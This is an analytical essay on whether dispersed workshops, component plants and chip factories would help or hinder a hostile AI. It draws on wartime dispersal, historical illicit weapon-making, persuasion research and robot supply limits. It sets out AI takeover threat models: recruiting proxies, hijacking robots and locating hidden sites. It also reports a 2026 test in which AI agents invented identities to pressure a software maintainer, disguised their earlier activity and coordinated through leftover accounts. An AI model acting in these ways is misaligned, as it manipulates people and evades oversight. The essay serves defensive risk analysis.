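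Western officials told Aris that such strikes were meant to slow Russian production, make it more expensive and force Russia to disperse it, but would not stop it. German experience suggests that forcing an enemy to disperse production can benefit the attacker considerably.

### Steps for a civilian producer

Companies in both wars found final assembly the easiest stage to split, because it needs few heavy machines. German workers could unbolt their jigs and carry them to a shed, and Ukrainian workers need little more than tables and tools. A maker of chlorine dosing valves could keep an assembly bench and a box of parts in each of several towns. Splitting assembly is cheap, so it makes sense to do it first, but it doesn't protect the earlier stages of production.

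The next step is to duplicate the process that the fewest sites can carry out. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that the Allies had concentrated too much on final assembly. They could have done more lasting damage by bombing the forges that made crankshafts, the makers of propeller blades, or the few foundries that cast complicated parts for jet engines. For a valve, the scarce process might be machining the sealing surface or testing the finished part. If a second source is impossible, as it nearly was for synthetic fuel, the remaining options are to stockpile the scarce input and to use equipment that doesn't need it.

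More sites also mean more journeys, so planners should arrange transport before they move the work. Each assembly site should hold several weeks of parts and have a second way to receive them. Shorter routes also help. Messerschmitt, for example, put its forest factories near its main plant and a motorway. Bombing did little damage inside a Daimler-Benz engine plant in a gypsum mine, but it cut the plant's power, water and rail links. The plant's managers concluded that an underground plant needed its own power, water, forge and foundry, and should do its own assembly.

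Dispersal is easier before an attack. Many German companies worked extra shifts to build up a reserve of parts before they moved, but by 1944 they were competing for toolmakers, trains and managers. A civilian producer that is not under attack can move one process at a time and check that parts from the new site fit.

Dispersal will still cost money every year. Suppose labour makes up 40% of the cost of a valve and dispersal requires 20% more labour, as Frydag estimated for aircraft. The valve then costs 8% more, before any spending on duplicate tools, inspection and transport.

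### When the attacker uses software

A hostile AI might be more persistent than the Allied air forces. Their losses over Schweinfurt gave the German bearing industry four months to repair and reorganise, but an AI loses almost nothing when an attempted break-in fails, so it can try again within minutes. A producer should not count on a similar pause.

Dispersal gave the most protection where bombers had to find and hit each site. Even a large plant was hard to hit. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, only about 20% of bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. An attacker who uses a shared software update doesn't have to find each site. Such an update is the kind of shared fault that *c* stands for in the earlier formula. Similarly, if brigades came to rely on Ukraine's new online ordering platform, an intruder who shut it down could delay orders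 to every approved manufacturer.

Recovery from a software attack could be faster than recovery from bombing, or much slower. Germany recovered quickly partly because its machines survived. By September 1944, bombs had destroyed only about 5% of the engine industry's machine tools. Most software attacks would also leave the machines intact, and a workshop with clean copies of its firmware and design files could restart within days. But if nobody knew which files the attacker had altered, workshops might have to stop until a laboratory had tested new parts.

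Hiding a workshop may work less well against an AI than it did against the Allies. Once German production dispersed, the Allies lost track of it. They estimated that Germany would make 22,440 aircraft in 1944, little more than half the true number. They relied heavily on aerial photographs, which don't show a shed under trees. But a hidden workshop still orders motors, uses electricity and receives deliveries. An AI that had broken into the computers of a few suppliers and couriers could look for addresses that receive the right mix of parts, then check them against location data from workers' phones.

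No AI is known to have found a hidden arms workshop this way, but Ukrainian analysts already do something similar by hand when they match landmarks in social media videos with satellite images to locate strikes in Russia. Physical defences can also reveal a target. Ukrainska Pravda observes that anti-drone nets show which Russian workshops matter most.

A workshop's address is less useful to a hostile AI than to an air force, because the AI has no bombs. To disrupt the workshop, the AI would have to break into its computers, cut off its supplies or find a person willing to damage it. Someone preparing for a hostile AI should therefore spend little on keeping workshops secret and more on machines that can run offline, clean copies of their software, and a second source of motors.

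## How small workshops have been used to make weapons

An AI that works through human proxies would face the same problems as any group that makes weapons without a government's permission. It would need machines, skilled people, materials, money, and enough secrecy to finish before the police stop it. Extra workshops would remove a real obstacle only if such groups lack machines, and in four earlier cases they mostly lacked other things.

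### Aum Shinrikyo's rifles

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, it had also tried to make 1,000 automatic rifles copied from a Russian model. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff statement from the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the cult's assets at $1 billion.

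The fullest account of the rifle programme is an appeal ruling on two cult members, published by the Courts of Japan. Cult leaders studied the rifle in Russia and smuggled parts of one back to Japan. They equipped a factory with computer-controlled machine tools, bought special steel and put many followers to work. The cult had also gained machines and experience by taking over a struggling ironworks. Police later seized tens of thousands of rifle parts.

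All this produced one finished rifle. According to the ruling, it was poorly made, couldn't fire automatically and had a flaw that made suitable ammunition hard to find. Press reports from 2000, collected in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies*, say that followers completed it by 1 January 1995 after numerous attempts, and describe it as "crude and useless". But the judges noted that it could still fire a powerful shot, and thought the cult might have made many deadly rifles before long if the police had come later.

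The police could have searched the cult's compound much earlier. Parents had complained about kidnappings since 1989. In July 1994, when rifle production began according to the Senate staff, officers answered a call about a strange smell near the compound, but the cult refused to let them in and they did not pursue the matter. The searches that ended the programme followed a kidnapping and the subway attack, so the cult's purchases of steel and machine tools had not alerted the police.

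One of the two defendants operated a lathe. From about June 1993 he shaped metal pieces from a drawing labelled only with a code. The cult planned to make 1,200 of them. He learned that they were rifle barrels in August 1994, when a superior gave him a new task and a gauge shaped exactly like a bullet for checking the result. The other defendant designed moulds for plastic parts without knowing what they were for, until someone gave him a real magazine to copy. Both men had an obvious reason to claim ignorance, but the court accepted their accounts.

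Both also carried on after they found out. The lathe operator led his team for more than six months and later helped destroy evidence. The court attributed this to blind obedience to the cult's teaching.

### Islamic State's factories

Islamic State made far more weapons than Aum Shinrikyo did, often in less impressive-looking workshops. In November 2016, Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons in war zones, visited six Islamic State production sites on the eastern edge of Mosul after Iraqi forces had captured them. Its report *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State’s military production* (2016) describes a "centrally controlled industrial production system" in which many sites followed the same precise technical guidelines.

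A later summary by Conflict Armament Research puts the output in the tens of thousands. IBTimes UK's *Industrial scale of Isis weapons manufacturing in east Mosul revealed* reports that investigators found more than 5,500 items at different stages of completion, from mortar rounds to rockets. In Fallujah, which Iraqi forces had retaken that June, single workshops had made many thousands of weapons within months, according to Rudaw's *‘Quasi-industrial scale’ manufacturing of ISIS weapons found in Fallujah*. A DW interview about the findings describes workshops that might look rudimentary but produced large numbers of weapons to a reasonably high standard.

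The group still had to import what it could not make. Iraq Oil Report's *Islamic State made weapons in Mosul up to military standards* mentions a "robust supply chain" of raw materials from Turkey. Production continued during the assault on Mosul, and some of the mortar rounds dated from October 2016, after the assault had begun, according to Bangor Daily News' *ISIS becoming more sophisticated in weapons production, report finds* (2016). These sites stopped producing weapons when Iraqi troops captured them.

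Islamic State's advantage over Aum was control of territory. It governed a large city, so it could take over workshops, direct their workers and inspect their output without worrying about the police. An AI's proxies in a functioning country could not do this. But the case shows that ordinary metalworking shops can make simple weapons when no government can stop them. In a country at risk of losing control of its towns, a new workshop might therefore serve whoever took over.

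### Printed guns

In 2013 an American group published files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Most printed guns that police now find combine printed parts with metal ones.

The best recent figures come from Everytown, an American gun-control group, which collected police records on nearly 350,000 guns recovered in more than 50 US cities between 2020 and 2024. The 20 cities with five full years of data on printed guns recovered 32 of them in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to an NPR story reposted as Briefly's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*. Recoveries of all guns fell over the same period.

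Printed guns are still a small share of the guns police recover. The 325 printed guns recovered in the 20 cities equal about 0.5% of the roughly 70,000 guns recovered each year in the full set of cities. The share within the 20 cities must be higher, because they recovered only some of the 70,000. Part of the increase may come from officers learning to recognise and record printed guns. Everytown campaigns for tighter controls, but the counts come from the police.

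Other countries' figures are less complete. Police Scotland (2025) reports recovering two printed firearms between 2020 and 2025, only one of which was a genuine lethal weapon. Crime statistics for England and Wales don't count offences with printed guns separately, according to the Home Office's *Firearms* (2026), a minister's answer to Parliament. In Australia, police seized homemade firearms in almost every state in 2025. But owners reported more than 9,000 firearms stolen over five years, according to Guardian Australia's figures in Briefly's *More than 1,000 guns and parts seized in illicit weapon crackdown*. For many criminals, theft may still be an easier source of guns than making them.

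A single homemade gun can do great harm. According to Everytown's account of its printed-gun initiative, the homemade gun used to kill Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in 2024 had a 3D-printed frame and silencer. The man who killed Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 also built his gun at home, but he did not rely on a printer.

The main advantage of printing a gun where guns are easy to buy is that it has no serial number. Makers elsewhere still have to find metal parts and ammunition, and Australian police say they target the whole supply chain, "from printers to imported parts". Police can also find a maker's equipment by chance. SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot* describes a 2021 search of an Adelaide home where officers found a printer, a printed semi-automatic rifle and a tub of parts. A desktop printer costs a few hundred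 dollars, so a publicly funded workshop would hardly make printed guns easier to produce.

### Drones assembled inside Russia

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with small drones launched from lorries parked nearby. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than 18 months to prepare. The SBU had smuggled drones into Russia, and Russian news outlets reported that its agents prepared them in rented premises in Chelyabinsk, a city in the Urals.

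Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed, which was still a heavy loss for Russia from such cheap weapons. The lorry drivers reportedly told investigators that they thought they were delivering wooden cabins. If so, they drove the weapons to within range of the bases without knowing about the plan.

A government ran this operation and supplied the money, explosives, trained pilots and agents. It had no permission to operate in Russia, so its hardest task was staying hidden, which it did for a year and a half. It didn't need a Russian factory because the drones' difficult parts came from elsewhere. Final assembly requires only a room and some hand tools, as in Ukraine's own drone workshops.

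### Would more machines have helped?

| Case | What the makers had | Main constraint | Likely effect of more local machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Money, machine tools, obedient workers | Gunmaking skill, then time | Little |
| Islamic State | A city's workshops and workers | Imported materials and control of territory | Little while it held the city |
| Makers of printed guns | Cheap printers and shared designs | Metal parts and ammunition, where laws are strict | Almost none |
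| Ukraine's SBU in Russia | Money, components, explosives, trained agents | Secrecy | None |

The table may understate the importance of machines, because all four cases involve people who got far enough for others to notice. A group that gave up because it could not find a lathe would probably have left no record. Aum needed its own factory partly because it could not trust outsiders, and its billion-dollar wealth gave it ways to solve that problem that a poorer group would not have.

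The cases also cover fairly simple weapons. A product that needs a rare machine, such as a large metal printer, might be different, because the first such machine in a region would give proxies something they could not get locally. A workshop that only does what nearby commercial shops already do gives them little extra help.

### What an AI could supply

Aum's shortage of skill is the most worrying of these constraints because an AI could provide the missing expertise. A capable model might have explained, perhaps within days, why the prototype performed badly and how to fix it. The cult already had the machines to follow that advice. More powerful AI could therefore make existing machines more dangerous even if nobody builds another workshop.

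Advice doesn't replace all of a machinist's skill, though. Someone still has to set up the machine, notice when a tool is wearing out and measure the part properly. An AI could guide a beginner by watching through a camera, but we can't tell from these four cases how much time that would save.

A hostile AI could also do much of the organising for which Islamic State needed officials and inspectors. One system could send drawings to dozens of sites, compare their measurements and track their stock. Evidence that current AI systems can do this is mixed. The shopkeeping agent that Andon Labs tested with journalists lost track of orders when dozens arrived at once.

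None of this gives an AI a machine. It would have to use someone else's, and there are three ways to do that.

**Taking over a machine.** An intruder can start a printer remotely, much as Bambu Lab's servers started idle printers by accident in 2023, but somebody then has to collect the finished part from a stranger's machine. Cutting machines are harder to use this way because an operator normally has to clamp the metal in place and change tools. Remote takeover is therefore much better suited to sabotage than to production.

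A hostile AI could send a drawing to a commercial shop and pay for the part. Aum's lathe operator worked on gun barrels for more than a year without recognising them, which suggests that a machinist may not be able to tell what a part is for from its drawing. But he belonged to a cult that discouraged questions, and he eventually worked out their purpose from the gauge. An ordinary machinist might ask sooner, or might not care as long as the customer pays. Parts ordered from separate shops also have to fit together, which proved difficult even for the German aircraft industry.

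The Japanese ruling shows why orders are hard to judge from the outside. The defendants argued that making parts was not making guns. The judges answered that the same act can mean different things depending on the maker's intent. A court can establish intent afterwards from testimony and seized documents, but a workshop that receives a drawing by email usually can't.

A recruited workshop owner could provide machines, skill and privacy, and could keep working for months. This would be the most valuable kind of access and the hardest to get. The Aum cult had it because the people making its weapons were believers. Kenichi Hirose, a member, testified that he was not surprised when the cult's founder ordered him in February 1994 to make 1,000 machine guns, because he already thought the weapons necessary, according to The Japan Times' *Cultist says Asahara ordered 1,000 machineguns be made*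 (2000).

### How well AI models can influence people

The security tests that AISI ran in July 2026 are the clearest known case of AI agents trying to manipulate strangers without being told to. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. One agent researched the people who ran a software project, then invented identities to put pressure on a maintainer. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. Another agent left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

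Recruiting a proxy would take this kind of persistence. But the attempt failed because the maintainer refused and a member of the public who suspected the code examined it safely. People who maintain public software expect bad code from strangers, while a machinist may be less suspicious of an odd bracket. The agent was running with reduced safeguards, and in several runs a faulty prompt also led it to think that the task had no permitted solution. It is unclear whether the agent always understood that it was dealing with real people.

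There is much more evidence on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, from ordinary volunteers to world-champion debaters, in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with an AI or a person. They were not told which they were talking to.

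Elite debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters. The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they can write quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and message length, they did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since participants were poor at telling false claims from true ones.

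In the experiment most relevant to recruiting proxies, participants talked to either an AI or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

Giving away 21p is very different from building weapons. The donors were helping a respected charity, risked nothing and had agreed to take part in a paid study. They also talked to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to telephone calls or to a persuader competing with a trusted friend. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and they detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the charity conversations. An AI could keep talking to a recruit every day, but the study did not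 test whether repetition makes the effect last.

A hostile AI would not need to persuade most people, however. Suppose it openly asks 20,000 workshop owners for help, and 1 in 5,000 agrees while 1 in 100 reports it (both rates are invented). It would gain four recruits and be reported 200 times. Better persuasion might double the number of recruits, but the reports would still be its larger problem.

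That makes an ordinary-looking order the more likely route. It requires a plausible customer and a payment, but no change in the owner's beliefs. A recruit might also begin with innocent work and learn the truth later, as Aum's two makers did. They stayed because they belonged to the cult, and a machinist with no loyalty to the customer would be much less certain to stay.

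## Whether more local production would help a hostile AI build robots

Any machinist who fills an AI's order, and any recruit who works for it, could stop work or call the police. A hostile AI would therefore have good reason to replace people with robots. The help it would get from new workshops depends on how many robots it would need and which of their parts are hard to make.

### Why a hostile AI would still need people

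AI systems depend on people to run data centres, power stations and chip factories. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. AI chips last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important firms at each step. Much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. The electricity supply would probably fail long before the chips wore out.

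The AI might first learn to do all this work itself. AI Impacts answers that it would have to practise or else risk its future on untested skills. An AI running a chip factory would be much easier to notice than one hiding its aims. The AI could also persuade or force specialists to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of people all over the world. One reader objects that the argument leaves out the AI's point of view and so misses partial solutions, such as storing spare chips. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it survives.

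Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they would die out too. She also writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while relying on people for important physical tasks. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites her for the stronger claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency. The difference matters because an AI that kept people at work would need far fewer robots.

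### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not to happen within ten years. In January 2026 she thought it might happen within five. Lee, a journalist who has reported on robots and self-driving cars, thinks the chance of it happening within 20 years is below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

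Part of the dispute is about humanoid robots. Companies already make thousands of them, but they aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their control software holds them back more than their bodies do. Coefficient Giving reports that the largest AI models for handling objects are trained with only about 1% of the computing power used for frontier models in other fields, which gives her view some support. These models seem to lack training data, but that could change quickly as more robots are put to use.

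Lee thinks robot bodies are a serious problem too. Robot hands are much less sensitive than human ones, and a robot isn't worth buying if a motor in its elbow wears out after a week. Even with a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. His main example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years earlier they worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but most places still don't have them. Lee admits that low profits may explain part of this. That weakens the comparison, because a robot that could do most manual work would attract far more investment.

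They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems on such work because automating it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. Elsewhere in Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she expects AI systems to take over AI research first, and that their successors could then learn physical skills from much less data than today's systems need.

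It is also unclear how much of the economy an AI would have to run. Lee points out that if it needs a metal from a mine in Chile, a person or a machine has to be at that mine. Cold Takes, a blog by Holden Karnofsky, suggests that automating a fairly short list of activities might be enough for explosive growth, including making computers, solar panels, and mining and manufacturing robots. The list would be longer if it included the parts and materials that go into those products, since even a single manufacturer like Ford has up to ten tiers of suppliers.

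Neither forecast comes from a calculation. Cotra wants somebody to map every stage of AI production and count the people each stage still needs, much as Ford's researchers mapped car parts. Until someone does, a funder can't rule out either view. A workshop built now might run for 20 years, so it will probably still be open when AI can do without people if Cotra is right, but probably not if Lee is.

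### An AI that directs people

A hostile AI might be able to rely on human workers for a long time. Cotra asks Lee whether a thousand unskilled people could sustain an AI population, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't tolerate it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because so many jobs need someone physically present. Cotra has in mind a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots, which Lee still finds implausible.

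She guesses that AI systems today depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep a hostile AI running. Recruiting them in secret would still be hard. At the invented rates used earlier for workshop owners, an AI that openly sought 1,000 recruits would be reported to the police about 50,000 times.

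An AI that ran ordinary companies could hire people for wages without having to recruit them to a cause, and most employees would have no reason to object.

### How fast robots could build more robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which production might grow once AI can do most mental work. They call their paper a rough research note.

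In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double what each worker produces, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better planning could triple firms' output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average one. The number of manual workers could also double as office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work. Multiplying the three gives a twelvefold increase, which they round to ten. Advice alone probably wouldn't achieve this, because a leading firm may also have better machines than its rivals.

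In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the robots and factories would take to double. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so at that rate factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. Running the factories day and night under AI direction might cut this to a year or less.

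The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the speed would do work worth $240,000 a year, so if it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories very quickly would also be expensive, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the paid human planners and engineers. Their appendix ends with a more cautious doubling time of "a few years", compared with six years for the last doubling of the world's robots.

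The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build almost anything. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and Davidson and Hadshar take this as a sign of how fast such machines might multiply. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls these kinds of biological comparisons weak evidence and says hardly anyone works out how difficult a particular technology would be to build. A funder choosing between workshops can ignore this stage.

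*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the one-year figure with better data. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumed that robots and chips replace all human labour and that nobody invents anything new. If the economy reinvested everything, its output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If it reinvested only half, doubling would take 20 months.

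Today's economy makes too few machine tools to start growing at that speed. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then two years to double again, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

Readers of a forum copy of *The Industrial Explosion* raised several objections, and Davidson himself mentioned another, about consumption:

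- **Mines are slow to open.** One reader cites averages of more than ten years from exploration to a feasible project, then 4.4 years of planning and construction. Davidson replies that slow mines needn't slow the robots. If robots double every year and a mine takes three years, planners can start enough mines to multiply their number by eight in each three-year cycle.
- **Solar panels take time to repay their energy.** They need one to four years to generate as much energy as it took to make them, so a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than that. Another reader answers that this limit applies to current panels and that better technology could reduce it.
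- **People will want to consume some of the output.** Davidson points out that his estimate assumes total reinvestment. The world now reinvests about 20%, and at that rate doubling would take five times as long.

Davidson's answer on mines works only if planners know years ahead what they'll need and can find enough good deposits. Consumption would slow a human economy more than it would slow a hostile AI, because the AI would have no reason to leave people their usual share of what the economy produces.

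A more basic problem is that both calculations assume an AI that can control robots as well as a person controls a body, which is part of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, argued similarly that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

### The gears in a robot's joints

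Robot production is still small where it would matter most to a hostile AI. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, estimate the following output:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
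| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the trend in humanoid robots because it starts from very small numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity rather than useful work.

If demand rose suddenly, the first shortage would be of factories. Building one takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

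They would also run short of reducers, the precision gear units that sit between a motor and a joint. A motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades the speed for enough force to lift a leg. Denain and Rivière assume a fairly simple humanoid with six planetary reducers, for joints that carry weight, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year:

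3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids

2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids

Either type would therefore limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. A third type, used in tight spaces such as wrists, would be enough for about a million. The next limits are torque sensors and precise position sensors, which would be enough for 1.25 million, and servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million.

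These limits apply only if nobody else needs the parts. Factories that make robotic arms also use reducers, so the real limit today is lower. More dexterous robots would lower it further. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, or powered joints, in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say such designs could increase demand for reducers threefold or more.

Reducers, however, are much easier to make than chips. They need accuracy to thousandths of a millimetre but no cleanrooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million. They assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots, so a capable AI might build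 humanoids faster.

Drone production faces fewer limits. Drones don't need precision reducers, and Ukraine's volunteers showed that people can assemble large numbers without a purpose-built factory. Propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually run short, but propellers are much easier to make than reducers. Denain and Rivière think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable by the end of 2030.

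More drones would help a hostile AI attack people but would do little to reduce its dependence on human labor. A small drone can carry explosives, but it can't replace a failed server or repair a power station. An AI would need robots with arms and hands for that work, so the supply of reducers would matter again.

### What workshops and component plants would add

General workshops can make a humanoid's brackets, covers and frame, but these parts aren't scarce. A skilled machinist with the right equipment could also cut gears. Suppose a government pays for 200 workshops, and each can make the ten main reducers for one humanoid every week. This is a generous assumption, since most workshops couldn't make even one reducer to the required accuracy. Together they would supply about 10,000 humanoids a year, or 2% of the current limit. They would have to stop making pump parts, and their customers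 would notice. Somebody would still have to buy the motors, sensors and chips.

The industrial explosion argument leads to a similar answer. If the number of machines doubles every year, starting with 1% more of them means reaching any later total about five days sooner (log₂(1.01) years). If doubling takes five years, it means reaching that total 26 days sooner. Few workshop programmes would add as much as 1% to a country's machines, and even fewer would add that much to the world's.

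An AI that wanted only a few robots could buy them and wouldn't need a workshop. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so fifty would cost about $675,000.

Workshops might be more useful for repairs. Lee thinks breakdowns are one of the main obstacles to replacing people, and local workshops are best at making spare parts. If a hostile AI already controlled thousands of robots, nearby machine shops could keep some of them working longer. But when a joint fails, the worn part will often be a reducer or a motor, which the workshop would have to get from elsewhere. The workshops would also need human operators unless the AI had already replaced them.

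Component plants could matter more than workshops. A plant that made an extra 300,000 planetary reducers a year would not raise the limit, because the supply of cycloidal reducers would still restrict production to 500,000 humanoids a year. If the plant also made 200,000 cycloidal reducers a year, the limit would rise by 50,000 humanoids a year, five times what the 200 workshops could supply at most.

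Even so, that change is small compared with the growth Denain and Rivière expect from commercial firms. It would also not affect humanoid production today, which is far below the limit. The extra plant would matter most in a rush to build robots, when robot makers would buy every reducer available. If a government only moved existing production to a second site, the limit would stay the same.

Plants therefore matter more than workshops, but how much more depends on the component. New producers of reducers and motors can enter the market within a few years, so keeping production of these parts concentrated would delay a hostile AI only briefly. Coefficient Giving lists as an open question whether robots contain any part that only one producer makes and others would struggle to copy. The advanced chips that AI systems run on clearly fit that description.

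### Chip factories as a means of stopping an AI

The blog essay *The Silicon Leash* argues that a superintelligent AI would be constrained by its dependence on the chip supply chain, because it could not get new chips without a working economy. According to the essay, ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A leading chip factory takes three to five years to build.

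If governments believed that an AI was becoming dangerous, they could close the few factories that supply its chips. Spreading chip production across more countries would protect the supply against accidents, but it would also make a deliberate shutdown harder. Suppose that each government with a factory has an 80% chance of acting in time (an invented figure), independently of the others. The chance of stopping production is 80% if one country has all the factories, but only about 33% (0.8⁵) if five countries have them, because all five governments must act.

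But closing the chip factories would weaken an AI only slowly. If chips last six years and an AI's chips are evenly spread in age, it would lose a sixth of them in the first year and half within three. Companies have installed most of their AI chips recently, so the decline would probably be slower at first. Cutting the power to a data centre stops its chips at once, wherever they were made. Concentrated chip production is therefore a way to limit an AI's growth over several years, but it would be little use in an emergency.

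Concentration would also give the same power to anyone else who controlled the factories. A government could deny chips to its rivals, and a company could decide whose AI can grow. A hostile AI that influenced the managers of a single dominant chipmaker might direct the chips to itself and leave its opponents without any. If there were five independent chipmakers and the AI influenced only one, the other four could keep supplying the people trying to stop it.

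Binder's account of automated industry strengthens this reply. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some power over them. A government with automated factories and weapons would need its people much less. The owner of the only advanced chip plant would then have enormous power, and few people could restrain that owner.

Some control would remain if production were spread across five chip factories in five countries, because all five would still need ASML's machines, spare parts and technicians. ASML could eventually stop them all by refusing to supply them. But a fire or a blockade could have the same effect, so a funder who counts ASML as a safeguard against AI must also count it as a supply risk. Governments that trust one another enough to shut their factories down together could share production and keep much of the control, while rivals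 may each fear that the others will keep their factories open.

Bringing chip factories home could also encourage companies to automate the jobs that keep AI dependent on people. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the interviewer, Clara Collier, observes that plans to make more chips in the US run into a shortage of trained people. Cotra expects companies to respond by automating more of the work, because AI that could do it would make it easier to expand production and move it to the US. Lee is less sure that automation would help, since most of the routine tasks are probably automated already. If Cotra is right, a funder could reduce the risk by paying to train technicians as well as to build the factory.

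Some people would apply the same idea to robots as well as chips. A reader of Understanding AI, Lee's newsletter, proposes banning robots that can do physical work only people can do now, such as repairing power lines or replacing servers, so that computers still need people to maintain them. Binder doubts that such bans could last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

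### Robots already in use

A hostile AI might not need to build or buy robots if it could take over other people's. Coefficient Giving asks how bad cyberattacks on widely used robots could get and how preventable they are, but gives no estimate. As with 3D printers, the danger is that one maker's software may run on a great many machines. Unitree has about 40% of the world market for quadruped robots, which implies that it made roughly 32,000 of them in 2025.

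Most robots now in use would be little help to an intruder. Robot vacuum cleaners have no hands, and robotic arms are usually bolted to a factory floor. Owners can switch a robot off, and a stolen one soon needs charging and repairs. Hijacked robots are therefore better suited to a short attack than to running power stations for years. A short attack could still be very serious, and Coefficient Giving warns that robots could pose catastrophic risks long before anyone has a robot army.

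This risk will grow as companies sell more capable robots, whether or not a town gets a new workshop. If makers reach the lower end of Denain and Rivière's range for 2030, they will sell 1.5 million humanoids a year. An intruder in one large maker's update system might then reach more robots in a night than the 200 workshops could help build in a decade.

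## Choosing controls on machines, orders and components

A government that pays for new workshops can also try to limit what people make in them. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) describes an early plan for such limits, for a machine far more powerful than a 3D printer. This "personal nanofactory" would be the size of a microwave oven, build products from individual atoms and be able to copy itself. Nobody has built one, but its inventors would have faced a choice much like a funder's today. Unrestricted nanofactories would let anyone make weapons, while heavy restriction would encourage people to develop the technology in secret and sell it on a black market.

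Phoenix and Treder wanted to let everyone have a factory but restrict what it could make. The simplest factory would hold a fixed set of safe designs, with no way to add more. They thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and worried that somebody might take the machine apart and reprogram it. They preferred to connect every factory to a central controller that would approve each job. A cryptographic signature would prove that a design came from the approved library, and a design could carry conditions, such as allowing only doctors to order certain medical tools. The controller could also switch off any factory model with a security flaw. In the strictest version, a factory that lost its connection would permanently disable itself.

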